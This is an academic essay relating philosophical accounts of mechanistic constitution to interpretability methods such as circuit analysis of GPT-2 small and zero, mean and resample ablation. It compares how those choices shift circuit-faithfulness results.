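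- Minimality: Φ would lose its coupling with ψ if any one member were missing.
- No de-coupling: the coupling persists however many further variables researchers add to V.

The car's windshield fails minimality because the hammer blow that stops the car also damages the engine, so the set remains coupled with the driving without the windshield. The air conditioning fails for a similar reason. It starts and stops with the car, but only because the engine drives both. Each of a person's two kidneys is a constituent of the regulation of salt concentration in the blood, even though either can regulate it alone. This is because each kidney belongs to some minimal set, though possibly not the same one. The bicycle's bottom bracket is not a constituent, because it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement.

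The no de-coupling condition makes a constitutive claim harder to establish than a causal one. One suitable intervention is enough to show that X causes Y, but to show that Φ constitutes ψ, researchers must show that no cause of ψ bypasses Φ. A finite number of experiments can only make that more probable. Baumgartner and Casini call for manipulations and background conditions that are as varied as possible. They give no general rule for when to stop, because that depends on the size of the original set and on how much researchers already know about the mechanism.

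One clear counterexample refutes the coupling of a set, but it does not show that any particular member is a non-constituent, because that member may belong to another set whose coupling nobody can break. Concluding that a member is not a constituent therefore also depends on a long unsuccessful search, in this case for such a set.

Krickel doubts that scientists reason like this. She also finds it unclear what justifies looking for an extra relation of constitution, since an explanation by common causes is always available. And if every intervention acts on both levels at once, there is no difference between bottom-up and top-down experiments, although Craver's account was partly an attempt to explain that difference.

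In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini left open how well NDC fits scientific practice. Serban and Holm (2018), in *Constitutive relevance and interlevel experiments*, took up the question for research on memory and long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons. They argue that NDC describes the interlevel experiments in this field better than mutual manipulability does, and that it yields practical advice on interpreting the results. Their argument answers part of Krickel's doubt, but only for one area of neuroscience.

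### Applying the search to a network

Baumgartner and Casini illustrate NDC with cars and organs, but it can also be applied to a neural network. One example is the claim that the 26 heads Wang and colleagues identified constitute indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with the logit difference as the measure. To test it, researchers would first collect as many ways of changing the logit difference as they could, such as using different names or sentence patterns, adding noise to the early layers, ablating components outside the set, and training the model further. In each case they would check whether any of the 26 heads had changed. Chhabra and colleagues' fine-tuning serves as one round of this search. The name movers changed along with the behaviour, so the coupling held.

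Recording alone would again make the test too easy to pass. Researchers could test the coupling more strictly by changing a name in the prompt while holding all 26 heads at their earlier values. If the logit difference still changed by a meaningful amount, the 26 heads would not be a constituting set.

Ablating a feature can never break its coupling with a behaviour, because the ablation changes the feature by design. Only an intervention that changes the behaviour without changing the feature could break it. Ablation is useful for testing whether a set of components is minimal. If overwriting one head changes the behaviour but not the other members of the set, that head is a necessary part of the set.

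NDC also suggests how to treat the first-layer MLP. Ablating it presumably changes what the later heads do. If every change in the MLP that affects the task also changes one of those heads, adding the MLP to the set of heads would be redundant, as adding the windshield was. The MLP would then be a constituent only if it belonged to a different minimal set.

Coupling is easier to break in a network than in a brain. A researcher can raise "John" above "Mary" without altering any head by adding a vector to the residual stream just before the final matrix. NDC covers every cause of the behaviour, including this one, so the 26 heads alone fail it. Adding the final residual stream to the set would make the heads redundant. With the parameters fixed, nothing can change the logits without changing the final residual stream, so it is coupled with the behaviour by itself. It would also pass for every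 other next-word behaviour of the model, which makes the result uninformative. Researchers could avoid this by considering only causes that arise in ordinary use, or by dividing the network into different variables, but NDC doesn't specify which restriction or division is right.

For a single feature, such as a direction associated with deception, the most useful result might be a counterexample in which a change to the prompt makes the model deceive more often while the direction's activation stays the same. The direction is then not a constituting set by itself, although it might still belong to a larger one. If many attempts to find a counterexample fail, that supports the claim that the direction is a constituting set by itself, and a few very different attempts support it more than a thousand similar prompts.

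### Could one intervention still be enough?

Baumgartner and Casini argue in their later paper with Krickel that a single fat-handed intervention can be conclusive if it is "horizontally surgical". Such an intervention changes the part and the whole simultaneously, but directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole.

Baumgartner and colleagues prove their result from two main assumptions: that every change in a whole comes with a simultaneous change in some constituent on every lower level, and that simultaneous changes cannot cause one another. Suppose that a horizontally surgical intervention changes φ and ψ, but that φ is not a constituent of ψ. Then some constituent of ψ on φ's level must have changed at the same time. The changes in φ and in that constituent cannot have caused each other, so the intervention must have caused both directly. This means it changed two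 things on one level, which contradicts the supposition that it was horizontally surgical.

In their example, a needle pricks a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, while the rat finds its way through a water maze. The needle changes both the oxygen level in a blood vessel and the spatial map that the hippocampus is generating. Since neurons, not the oxygen, constitute the map-making, the needle must have affected some neurons as well.

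An experimenter can rely on this result only after showing that the intervention did not directly change anything else at the same level. This is hard to show in a brain. In a network, the researcher knows exactly which numbers the ablation overwrote, but overwriting one direction changes many neurons. Whether the ablation changed only one thing therefore depends on whether the level consists of directions or neurons.

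Simultaneity is a bigger obstacle, because the logit difference changes after the head does, once the later layers have run. If ψ is instead the whole run from prompt to answer, overwriting any activation changes ψ immediately, so every activation might count as a constituent.

Krickel's own account avoids the need for simultaneous change by dividing the whole behaviour into stages. She points out that a nerve impulse rises, peaks, declines and passes through a recovery period, and different components matter at different stages. A single variable for the whole impulse leaves out these differences. On her account, a spatial part of the behaviour is a constituent if an earlier stage of the behaviour causes its activity and its activity causes a later stage. For example, when a mouse swims through a water maze, a left turn may change the activity of its hippocampus, and that activity may then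 help the mouse find the hidden platform.

The part and these stages occur at different times, so Krickel can treat the relations between them as causal while denying that the part causes the whole. Two successful interventions are then enough in principle, one on an earlier stage and one on the part, and an ablation could be the second. Craver and colleagues' 2021 account is similar, but it equates constitutive relevance with being on the causal process between a behaviour's input and its output.

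## Is constitution anything more than causal mediation?

If constituents are whatever lies on the causal process between input and output, ordinary causal experiments can find them without the open-ended search that NDC requires. A researcher could ablate a feature, run a few further experiments and show what a behaviour consists of. Critics object that "the feature constitutes the behaviour" would then mean little more than "the input affects the output partly through the feature".

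### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues split the single variable ψ into an input, ψᵢₙ, and an output, ψₒᵤₜ. For the worm, these are the touch on the head and the backward movement. Baumgartner and Gebharter had considered three possible structures for an intervention I on a whole and found none of them acceptable. The split makes a fourth available:

I → ψᵢₙ → … → φ → … → ψₒᵤₜ

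In this structure, the touch causes ALML to fire, and the firing helps cause the later movement, so no arrow joins a whole to its own part.

Mutual manipulability then gives way to matched interlevel experiments, or MIE. Four conditions together suffice to establish that a part's activity φ is constitutively relevant to ψ:

- Inhibition: when experimenters bring about ψᵢₙ but prevent or reduce φ, ψₒᵤₜ changes or fails to occur.
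- Stimulation: when experimenters produce φ directly, ψₒᵤₜ occurs.
- Activation: when experimenters bring about ψᵢₙ and ψₒᵤₜ follows, φ occurs too.
- Matching: the activity that experimenters prevent or produce is of the same kind as the activity they record, and the two ranges of values overlap.

Craver and colleagues motivate the matching condition with ALML, a touch neuron in the worm. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and stimulating ALML far more strongly poisons the neuron and can kill it. Touch therefore changes the firing rate, and changes in the firing rate can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair can't kill it because the two causal claims are true of different firing rates. The kind of activity has to match as well. If a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts and an experimenter drives it at a steady 80 spikes a second, both are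 called "activation" but they are different activities. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of what counts as the same kind of activity or as enough overlap.

According to Craver and colleagues, constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, which these experiments detect. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defined betweenness in terms of probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if C is more probable given B than given A, and if A makes no further difference to C's probability once B has occurred. Wesley Salmon objected that a footballer can score off the referee's head, and that the bounce lies between the kick and the goal even if it made the goal less likely. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process in which the input helps produce the part's activity and that activity helps produce the output. They treat experiments as evidence of such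 a process, not as a definition of it.

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small resemble the referee's head. They respond to the prompt and affect the answer, so they lie causally between the two, even though they lower the score of the correct name. But they would fail the stimulation test, because activating them more strongly does not produce "Mary".

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Craver and colleagues describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation. Mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl put into its modern form, measures how far a cause acts through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, illustrates it with an imaginary drug that lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure. The scientists suspect that the drug works better in people whose blood pressure is high. Suppose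 that cholesterol falls by these amounts:

| | Normal blood pressure | Raised blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Drug | 10 | 30 |

The total effect of taking the drug is 30, because the drug also raises the patient's blood pressure. The natural direct effect is 10, the effect the drug would have if blood pressure stayed at the level it would have without the drug. The natural indirect effect is 0, the effect of changing the patient's blood pressure to the level the drug would have caused, without giving the drug.

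The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total because the drug and the raised blood pressure interact. Giving patients the drug and then restoring normal blood pressure would reduce the benefit from 30 to 10, but raising blood pressure without the drug would produce no benefit. Blood pressure therefore passes the inhibition test and fails the stimulation test, even though part of the drug's benefit depends on it.

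Mueller and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as a whole in these terms. A network's computation is already a causal graph, with the prompt as the cause, the output as the effect and every internal unit between them as a possible mediator. Suppose that x is a control prompt, x′ is a prompt that produces the behaviour, and Z(x′) is the value that a component Z takes on x′. With m as the behavioural measure:

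total effect = m(x′) − m(x)

indirect effect through Z = m(x, with Z set to Z(x′)) − m(x)

The second formula describes activation patching. An ablation makes a similar comparison but may set Z to a value, such as zero, that it has on neither prompt. Weinberger uses the example of a refrigerator to explain why natural values are preferable. To find out whether the door controls the light through a button, one opens the door and presses the button, because closing the door would also press it. If the button had some third state, forcing it into that state would not show how the door normally affects the light. The matching condition has much the same purpose as the preference for natural values.

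Researchers could run all the experiments on a name mover head in GPT-2 small. The prompt x′ could be the Mary and John sentence, and x the same sentence ending in "Peter gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice. For the inhibition test, they would run x′ with the head's activation from x and see whether "Mary" loses its lead over "John". For the stimulation test, they would run x with the head's activation from x′ and see whether "Mary" gains a lead. For the activation test, they would record the head on both prompts. Both substituted activations come from real sentences, so the matching condition is easy to meet. If all the tests succeeded, the head would be a constituent of the process on Craver and colleagues' account, but an ablation alone covers only the inhibition test.

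### What does "between" mean?

Baumgartner and Casini argued in 2025 that "causally between" could mean three different things, and that MIE fits none of them.

On the path reading, a constituent lies on a chain of causal arrows from ψᵢₙ to ψₒᵤₜ. Each arrow requires only that some change in one variable make a difference to the next. MIE establishes such a path, but not all of its requirements are necessary. The activation experiment shows that the input affects the part, and either of the other two experiments shows that the part affects the output, so one of those two is redundant. The matching condition is also redundant, since the two arrows may involve different values of φ. This reading would also place ALML's firing between a gentle touch and the neuron's death, which Craver and colleagues wanted to rule out.

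The process reading is stricter. There must be some circumstances in which a value of the input causes a value of φ and that same value of φ causes the output. Matching now has a purpose, but Baumgartner and Casini show that a part can pass every MIE test without meeting this requirement. In their counterexample, the input can reach the output by way of φ or by way of another part, ω. All four variables are either on or off. The system also has a background condition with three settings, D₁, D₂ and D₃, which the input does not affect. With ↔ meaning "exactly when", these rules govern it:

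ω ↔ ψᵢₙ

φ ↔ D₁ ∨ (D₃ ∧ ψᵢₙ)

ψₒᵤₜ ↔ (D₁ ∧ ω ∧ φ) ∨ (D₂ ∧ φ) ∨ (D₃ ∧ ω)

Each of the three experiments succeeds in a different background:

| Background | When φ is on | When the output is on | Successful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | Always | When ω and φ are both on | Inhibition: with the input on, switching φ off switches the output off |
| D₂ | Only if experimenters switch it on | When φ is on | Stimulation: switching φ on switches the output on |
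| D₃ | When the input is on | When ω is on | Activation: switching the input on switches on both φ and the output |

The matching condition holds too, because "on" is the relevant value of φ throughout. φ is therefore a constituent according to MIE. But the input never affects the output through φ, because in D₁ and D₂ the input makes no difference to φ, and in D₃ φ makes no difference to the output.

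Baumgartner and Casini point out that a test Woodward describes gives the right answer. Experimenters hold ω fixed and switch the input on and off. The output does not change in any of the three backgrounds, so φ transmits no influence. If they hold φ off instead, the output still follows the input in D₃, which shows that ω transmits the influence. The test works only if experimenters already know the possible paths, can intervene on one variable at a time and can keep the background stable.

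The counterexample works against MIE as Craver and colleagues state it, because they do not require the same background in every experiment. Adding that requirement would block the counterexample, since φ does not pass both the inhibition and the stimulation test in any single background. With the background fixed, a matched stimulation experiment also measures the natural indirect effect, and a nonzero result shows that influence can travel through the part.

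This repair is easier to carry out in a network than in a worm, because researchers can rerun a prompt with every other number unchanged and they know all the paths in advance. They can still make the mistake the counterexample illustrates if they ablate a head on one set of prompts, patch it on another and record from it on a third. Averaging over one mixed set is no safer. If a third of the prompts behaved like each of the three backgrounds, all the average effects would differ from zero, and φ would appear to pass every test.

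The modulation reading comes from the bottom bracket of the bicycle, which Craver and colleagues count as a constituent although pedalling does not change it. They argue that the bracket is part of an event, the turning of the spindle, that occurs between the pedalling and the movement. Baumgartner and Casini compare it to the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts the fire only if there is oxygen, but the match does not produce the oxygen:

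match → fire ← oxygen

Oxygen and the bracket are both standing conditions. They change how much the input matters, but the input does not act through them. Like the friction of the tyres and the weight of the frame, the bracket is part of an event that happens between the pedalling and the movement. That puts it between them in time, but not causally.

Craver and colleagues could respond by counting standing conditions as a second type of constituent. Gravity, a moderate temperature and countless other things would then be constituents of cycling. Limiting the standing conditions to parts of the bicycle would exclude gravity but bring back the acting whole, S, which the 2021 account was meant to do without. The process reading is the most defensible of the three, but it requires giving up the bracket.

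### What follows when a part fails?

MIE is only a sufficient condition, so a part that fails one of the tests may still be a constituent. Craver and colleagues accept this because some real components are redundant and fail the inhibition test, as either of two kidneys might, while others are fixed structures that nobody can stimulate. They suggest looking for other evidence in such cases, for example about timing or physical connections.

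Baumgartner and Casini reply that this abandons a main purpose of the 2007 theory, which was to distinguish constituents from everything else. Their example is the debate about extended cognition, the idea that tools outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Some philosophers have proposed MIE as a neutral way to settle which tools are part of thinking, and one has used it to argue that a wearable holographic device is a constituent of predicting a protein's structure. But a test that can only include things is not neutral, because opponents of extended cognition could never use it to show that a device falls outside the mind.

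The same problem arises in a network. If a developer finds a feature that passes every MIE test for deception, they still have no grounds to rule out other features, and even a feature that fails the tests may still be involved. At best, MIE could produce a growing list of constituents without showing when it is complete.

### Is there a constitutive remainder?

Weinberger had already criticised an earlier account on which components (φ) lie between a mechanism's input (ψᵢₙ) and output (ψₒᵤₜ). Suppose that X causes Y and Y causes Z, and call the whole chain C. Y is part of C, and C does not cause Y. This apparently new, non-causal relation comes only from giving the chain a name. As Weinberger puts it, "part-whole relationships are cheap". We could relabel ψᵢₙ, φ and ψₒᵤₜ as X, Y and Z without losing any explanatory value.

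Şerban extends this criticism to MIE. She agrees that MIE solves the problem of incoherent interventions, but argues that it does so by replacing a hierarchy of parts and wholes with a sequence of events in time. Using classic experiments on the nerve impulse, she argues that research that meets MIE's conditions establishes causal mediation and needs no constitutive interpretation. She considers the defences that there are two types of constitution, that constitutive explanations have a value of their own, and that mechanisms have levels, but thinks none of them works once one identifies constitution with causal betweenness. She thinks research on mechanisms still has explanatory power, which comes from good methods for studying complex causal structures at several scales.

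The best reply is that an event can cause later stages of a process and still be part of that process. The second leg of a relay race helps to cause the finish, and it is also part of the race. Similarly, ALML's firing causes later events in the worm's retreat and is itself one of the events that make up the retreat. A defender can add that reducing constitution to mediation does not eliminate it. Craver and colleagues say that causal betweenness is what makes claims of constitutive relevance true, so on their account such claims can be true.

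This reply lets researchers keep the word "constitutes", which sounds stronger than "mediates" but supports no further inferences or predictions. If constitution is just mediation, anyone who has shown that a feature mediates deception on certain prompts has also shown that it helps to constitute deception on those prompts.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, objects that causal betweenness also eliminates levels. A neuron's firing is a process, so one can replace it with the chain of molecular events inside it, and continue until there is a single flat chain of fundamental events. "Neuron" and "retreat" would then be only convenient labels for parts of the chain. Kistler rejects this result because biologists manipulate and measure neurons and whole worms, not just their smallest parts. He proposes keeping the causal experiments and adding facts about place and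 time. A part is a constituent if it passes the experiments, lies inside the system and is active between the start and the finish.

Kistler doubts that nature has a bottom level, but a network's computation has one, which is simple arithmetic. The computation can be described completely at that level, so it is fair to ask whether "name mover head" is more than a convenient label. Kistler's extra requirement does not help much here, since every activation meets it by lying inside the model and occurring between the prompt and the answer.

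In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, a reply to Kistler, Aizawa makes a better case that constitution is more than causal mediation. Aizawa argues that scientists often support claims about what something consists of without any interlevel experiments. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane at a chosen level and measured the current. With sodium in the surrounding solution, the current at first flowed inwards. Without sodium it flowed outwards, and when they restored the sodium it flowed inwards again. They could not measure the movement of sodium ions directly, but they inferred it because it would explain the currents, given what they knew about the concentrations of sodium inside and outside the fibre.

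This current consists of the movement of sodium ions, so the relation between them is not mediation. Similarly, the strength of a direction in a network, φᵀh, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector h, and those numbers determine the sum without having to cause anything. Constitution is therefore more than mediation in at least some cases. But we can work out how a direction depends on its neurons by arithmetic, without any ablation. Weinberger would probably compare this dependence to the way an object's weight depends on the weights of its parts, which does not explain how the parts work together. The disputed claim is that a head or a direction helps to constitute the process of finding the right name, and for that claim the 2021 account offers nothing beyond mediation.

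### Almost everything in a network lies between

Causal betweenness is also a very weak condition in a transformer. The model computes every activation from the prompt, and almost every activation will affect the answer at least slightly if the measure is the exact logit difference. One of the few exceptions is the last layer's output at earlier positions in the text, which the model does not use to predict the word after the final position.

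MIE's tests on natural values exclude little, because MIE does not distinguish preparatory work from work specific to the task. The first-layer MLP in GPT-2 small, which seems to do general preparatory work, could well pass them all. Ablating it harms the Mary and John task, and its activations vary with the prompt. Copying its activations from the Mary and John sentence into the control sentence could well carry over the information that "John" occurs twice, and so give "Mary" the lead.

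A coarser measure would admit fewer components. If ψₒᵤₜ is the model ranking the right name first, an activation that shifts the logits slightly will usually fail the inhibition test. But a component that makes a real contribution may also fail it when the right name's logit is well above the others. The list of constituents would then depend on the threshold the researcher chooses.

Mueller and colleagues require more than mediation for a good explanation. They look for a small set of components that accounts for the behaviour over a wide range of inputs, affects little else (which they call selectivity) and stays faithful to the original model. They also exclude trivial answers such as the entire network, which perfectly mediates everything it does. Selectivity would probably exclude the first-layer MLP, but they note that researchers seldom measure it and tend to assume that a small, faithful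 set will also be selective. These are standards for choosing among mediators, so they go beyond causal betweenness.

Fixed parts of a network resemble the bicycle's bottom bracket and raise the opposite problem. One example is a bias, a number the model learns in training and then adds to a component's output on every input. Normalisation is a mixed case. Before each block, the model rescales the residual stream according to a measure of its spread, then multiplies it by learned numbers called gains, which are also fixed. The spread varies with the prompt, so it lies on the causal path, but it reflects the whole vector rather than any particular task.

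If the bracket is a constituent, then so is every parameter that the answer depends on, and restricting constituents to parts of the model does not shorten the list. If the bracket is not a constituent, then no parameter is part of any behaviour, although only the parameters distinguish a model that finds the right name from an untrained one. One way to avoid both conclusions is to assign the parameters to the model's standing disposition and the activations to the process on a particular run. MIE would then apply only to the run, and finding out what the disposition consists of would require a different test.

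## What do zero, mean and resample ablation each measure?

Many components behave partly like a learned bias, because their activations vary around a nonzero average. Some substitute values remove only the variation, while others also remove the average, so the same component can look essential in one ablation experiment and irrelevant in another.

### Three substitutes, three questions

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let ā be its average over a reference dataset D. The activation then has a constant part and a varying part:

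a(x) = ā + [a(x) − ā]

With m as the behavioural measure, the three common substitutes give three different ablation effects:

- Zero ablation: average over x of [ m(x) − m(x | do(a = 0)) ]
- Mean ablation: average over x of [ m(x) − m(x | do(a = ā)) ]
- Resample ablation: average over x and x̃ of [ m(x) − m(x | do(a = a(x̃))) ], where x̃ is another input from D

Zero ablation removes both the mean ā and the variation around it, so it shows how the model would behave if the component wrote nothing. Mean ablation keeps ā and removes the variation, so it shows how the model would behave if the component wrote the same thing whatever the input. Resample ablation keeps whatever is the same across D and takes the rest from a different text, so it shows how the model would behave if the component had responded to that text instead.

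People who use zero ablation value it because it actually removes a component. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, wanted to cut a model down to the parts it needs for one task. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero has the same effect as deleting the component. Mean ablation has the same effect as replacing the component with a fixed bias.

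Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation for their study of GPT-2 small. They argued that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the average activation as an implicit bias term. They also found zero ablation gave noisy results.

Resample ablation has the advantage of substituting a value that the component actually takes on some input, whereas a mean value may never occur. This makes it the easiest of the three to reconcile with the matching condition in Craver and colleagues' 2021 account.

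However, resampling can also supply wrong information rather than just removing information. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe a task in which Pythia-2.8B must say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they resampled the whole model, it was never right, because the substitute activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport.

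### Presence and information

An example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose an activation a is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. The output equals a signal s when a exceeds 3, and is 0 otherwise.

| Ablation | Value of a | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | s | – |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | s |
| Mean | 5 | s | 0 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | s | 0 |

Zero ablation destroys the output, while mean and resample ablation leave it intact. The output needs a to be above 3, but it makes no difference whether a is 4 or 6. So a's presence is necessary, but the information it carries is not. The activation is a standing condition that lets the signal through, like the oxygen in a forest fire.

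If the threshold were 5.5, the information would matter, because the output would be s when a is 6 and 0 when a is 4. Each of the three ablations would give the wrong output half the time. But under resampling, a researcher who looked only at the average output would miss these errors. The average would stay at s/2, because the resampled values are 6 as often as the original ones.

Miller and colleagues describe a real network with the same structure as the first version. It is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler rather than training, so researchers know exactly how it works. At each position it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the connection changes nothing that the model uses, whereas zero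 ablation removes the positions.

This had already caused a misjudgement in 2023, when Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms on the compiled model. All three used or approximated resampling, but the "correct" circuit included the position connection, so they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues removed that connection from the "correct" circuit and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Whether the position connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, and no experiment can decide that.

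In a trained model too, removing a component's output can have a much larger effect than removing only the information it carries. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small for a task in which it completes a three-letter acronym. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the model, not counting its vocabulary matrices, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy. The model pruned with mean ablation kept all its MLPs but only two of its 144 attention heads, so constants could replace the outputs of the other 142 heads on these prompts.

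García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zero ablation did more harm because it pushed later components into unfamiliar states. An effect that appears only under zero ablation could come from those unfamiliar states or from the loss of a useful constant. This experiment doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show that the model needs 142 constant offsets.

### The reference data are part of the claim

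Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the reference data, so a different dataset can change the result. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". One name occurs twice in every ordinary Mary and John sentence, so if they had averaged over those, a head that signals the repetition would have kept signalling it after the ablation. They also averaged separately within each sentence template to keep each position's grammatical role constant.

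Their results are therefore about how GPT-2 small picks the right name *given* that the sentence calls for a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who take that as given.

Causal scrubbing makes the dependence on reference data explicit, because the hypothesis determines which reference inputs researchers use. For example, to test whether a component detects that a number is even, they replace its activation on one input with an even number with its activation on another. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should stay the same.

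The constants can also encode which task to perform. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they looked for a small set of neurons that could perform it while every other neuron was fixed at its average. For the copy circuit, the averages came only from copying examples. When they gave this circuit swapping problems, it mostly kept copying. On the symbols where the two answers differ, its agreement score with the full model was 0.01 out of 1.

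Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit keeps its original function. Another possible explanation is that the ablated neurons, which were held at their average activations from the copying task, passed on the instruction to copy regardless of the prompt. The circuit would then explain how the model copies, but not how it identifies copying as the task.

The same problem could arise with a deception direction. Suppose the direction is about equally active on every deceptive prompt. If researchers average over deceptive prompts, mean ablation will barely change its activation, and the model will go on deceiving even if it can't deceive without the direction. Averaging over closely matched honest prompts would be a much better test.

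Which parts look like constituents also depends on the reference data. Mean and resample ablation seem to distinguish constituents from standing conditions, since ablating a part that only supplies a constant has no effect, but a part can be constant in one dataset and vary in another. For example, the need for a name is constant across Mary and John sentences but varies across ordinary text. A head that signals this need would look like a standing condition if the reference data were Mary and John sentences, and like a constituent if they were ordinary text. Researchers can defend a choice of dataset by saying which behaviour they want to explain, but then they have settled part of the boundary between constituents and standing conditions before running the ablation.

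### How much do the results shift?

Wang and colleagues measured how well their 26 heads account for the task by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing logit differences:

faithfulness = 100 × (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the full model)

The result was 87%. When Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small changes to the method, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

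Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. The median was well over 100% when they used both connections and the specific token positions that the circuit names, even though this version best represents the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.

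The score also depended on the size of the reference dataset, even when the kind of content stayed the same. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. It also rose when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by the other. Individual prompts varied widely, and a few scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero. So 87% fairly describes the average under one procedure, but it is weak evidence of how well the circuit explains any particular answer.

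The choice of ablation can also change which components researchers find. Mondorf and colleagues searched for circuits using both zero and mean ablation. The two methods found circuits of similar size but with noticeably different neurons, especially for operations on a single string. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because searches using the same ablation with different random seeds reliably found the same circuit.

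Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, found a similar discrepancy when they tried to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text. They trained a procedure to choose which of the model's 11,611 connections to ablate. With zero ablation it chose 12, and the average toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1. With mean ablation it chose 84, and toxicity fell to 0.280. The two runs gave slightly different weight to removing toxicity, so the comparison isn't exact, but the list of connections that appear to produce toxic text was seven times as long with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

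### Rare words, common words and a disappearing advantage

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used all three methods to test whether language models process rare and common words differently. In their main task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. Each sequence used words from one of four frequency bands, from low to very high, based on how often the words occur in the model's training data. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The researchers matched word length across the bands and tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

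The circuits came from ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and discards each one whose resampling barely changes the output. The substitute activations came from sequences in which random words from the same band replaced the second copy of the five words. Three runs for each condition and model produced 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed specialised. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences had any function. They started with the core of connections that all five conditions shared, added the connections that ACDC found for only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. If the added connections were specialised, they should help mainly in their own condition.

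Under resample ablation, they helped almost equally everywhere. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points in the connections' own condition and by 73.3 points in the others. A small advantage for the home condition remained, and it was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers repeated the test with zero and mean ablation, which gave these advantages in percentage points:

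| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Under zero ablation the advantage shrank or vanished, and in the 410M and 1B models it reversed very slightly. Under mean ablation it was not statistically significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the resampling procedure rather than from real specialisation.

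The figures support that conclusion only weakly. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. The 160M model provides better evidence, because the added connections still raised its accuracy by 12.7 points, equally in every condition. The results under mean ablation, if anything, suggest the opposite conclusion. In the three largest models the advantage was two to four times as large as under resampling, though it was not statistically significant. When the researchers added a band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three runs for every model.

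Their second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, shows how to compare the methods properly. Only the 410M model had a significant advantage under resampling (1.9 points), which fell to 0.2 points under zero ablation. But a direct test of the difference between the two methods was not significant (p = 0.22). Bayat Makou and colleagues rightly warn that a result can be significant under one method and not under another without the methods disagreeing, and this applies equally to the copying task.

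Their broader conclusion, that the model copies rare and common words by the same mechanism, doesn't depend on explaining the leftover advantage. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also transplanted the residual stream at the final position from a sequence in one band into a sequence in another. At the best layer, each of the four larger models then produced the donor sequence's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as with transplants within a band. The smallest model, which often fails the task anyway, produced the donor's target 47% of the time with both kinds of transplant.

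They also checked that their tests could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table. Using separate ablations, they confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two routes. In those six, connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

### When does agreement add evidence?

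Agreement between methods is most useful when the methods could have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose zero-ablating a name mover head lowers the logit difference. The model may have lost information about the name, lost a constant that later layers rely on, or been disrupted by an unusual value. If mean ablation over three-name sentences has a similar effect, the lost constant is a much less likely explanation. If resample ablation also has a similar effect, the unusual value is a much less likely explanation too.

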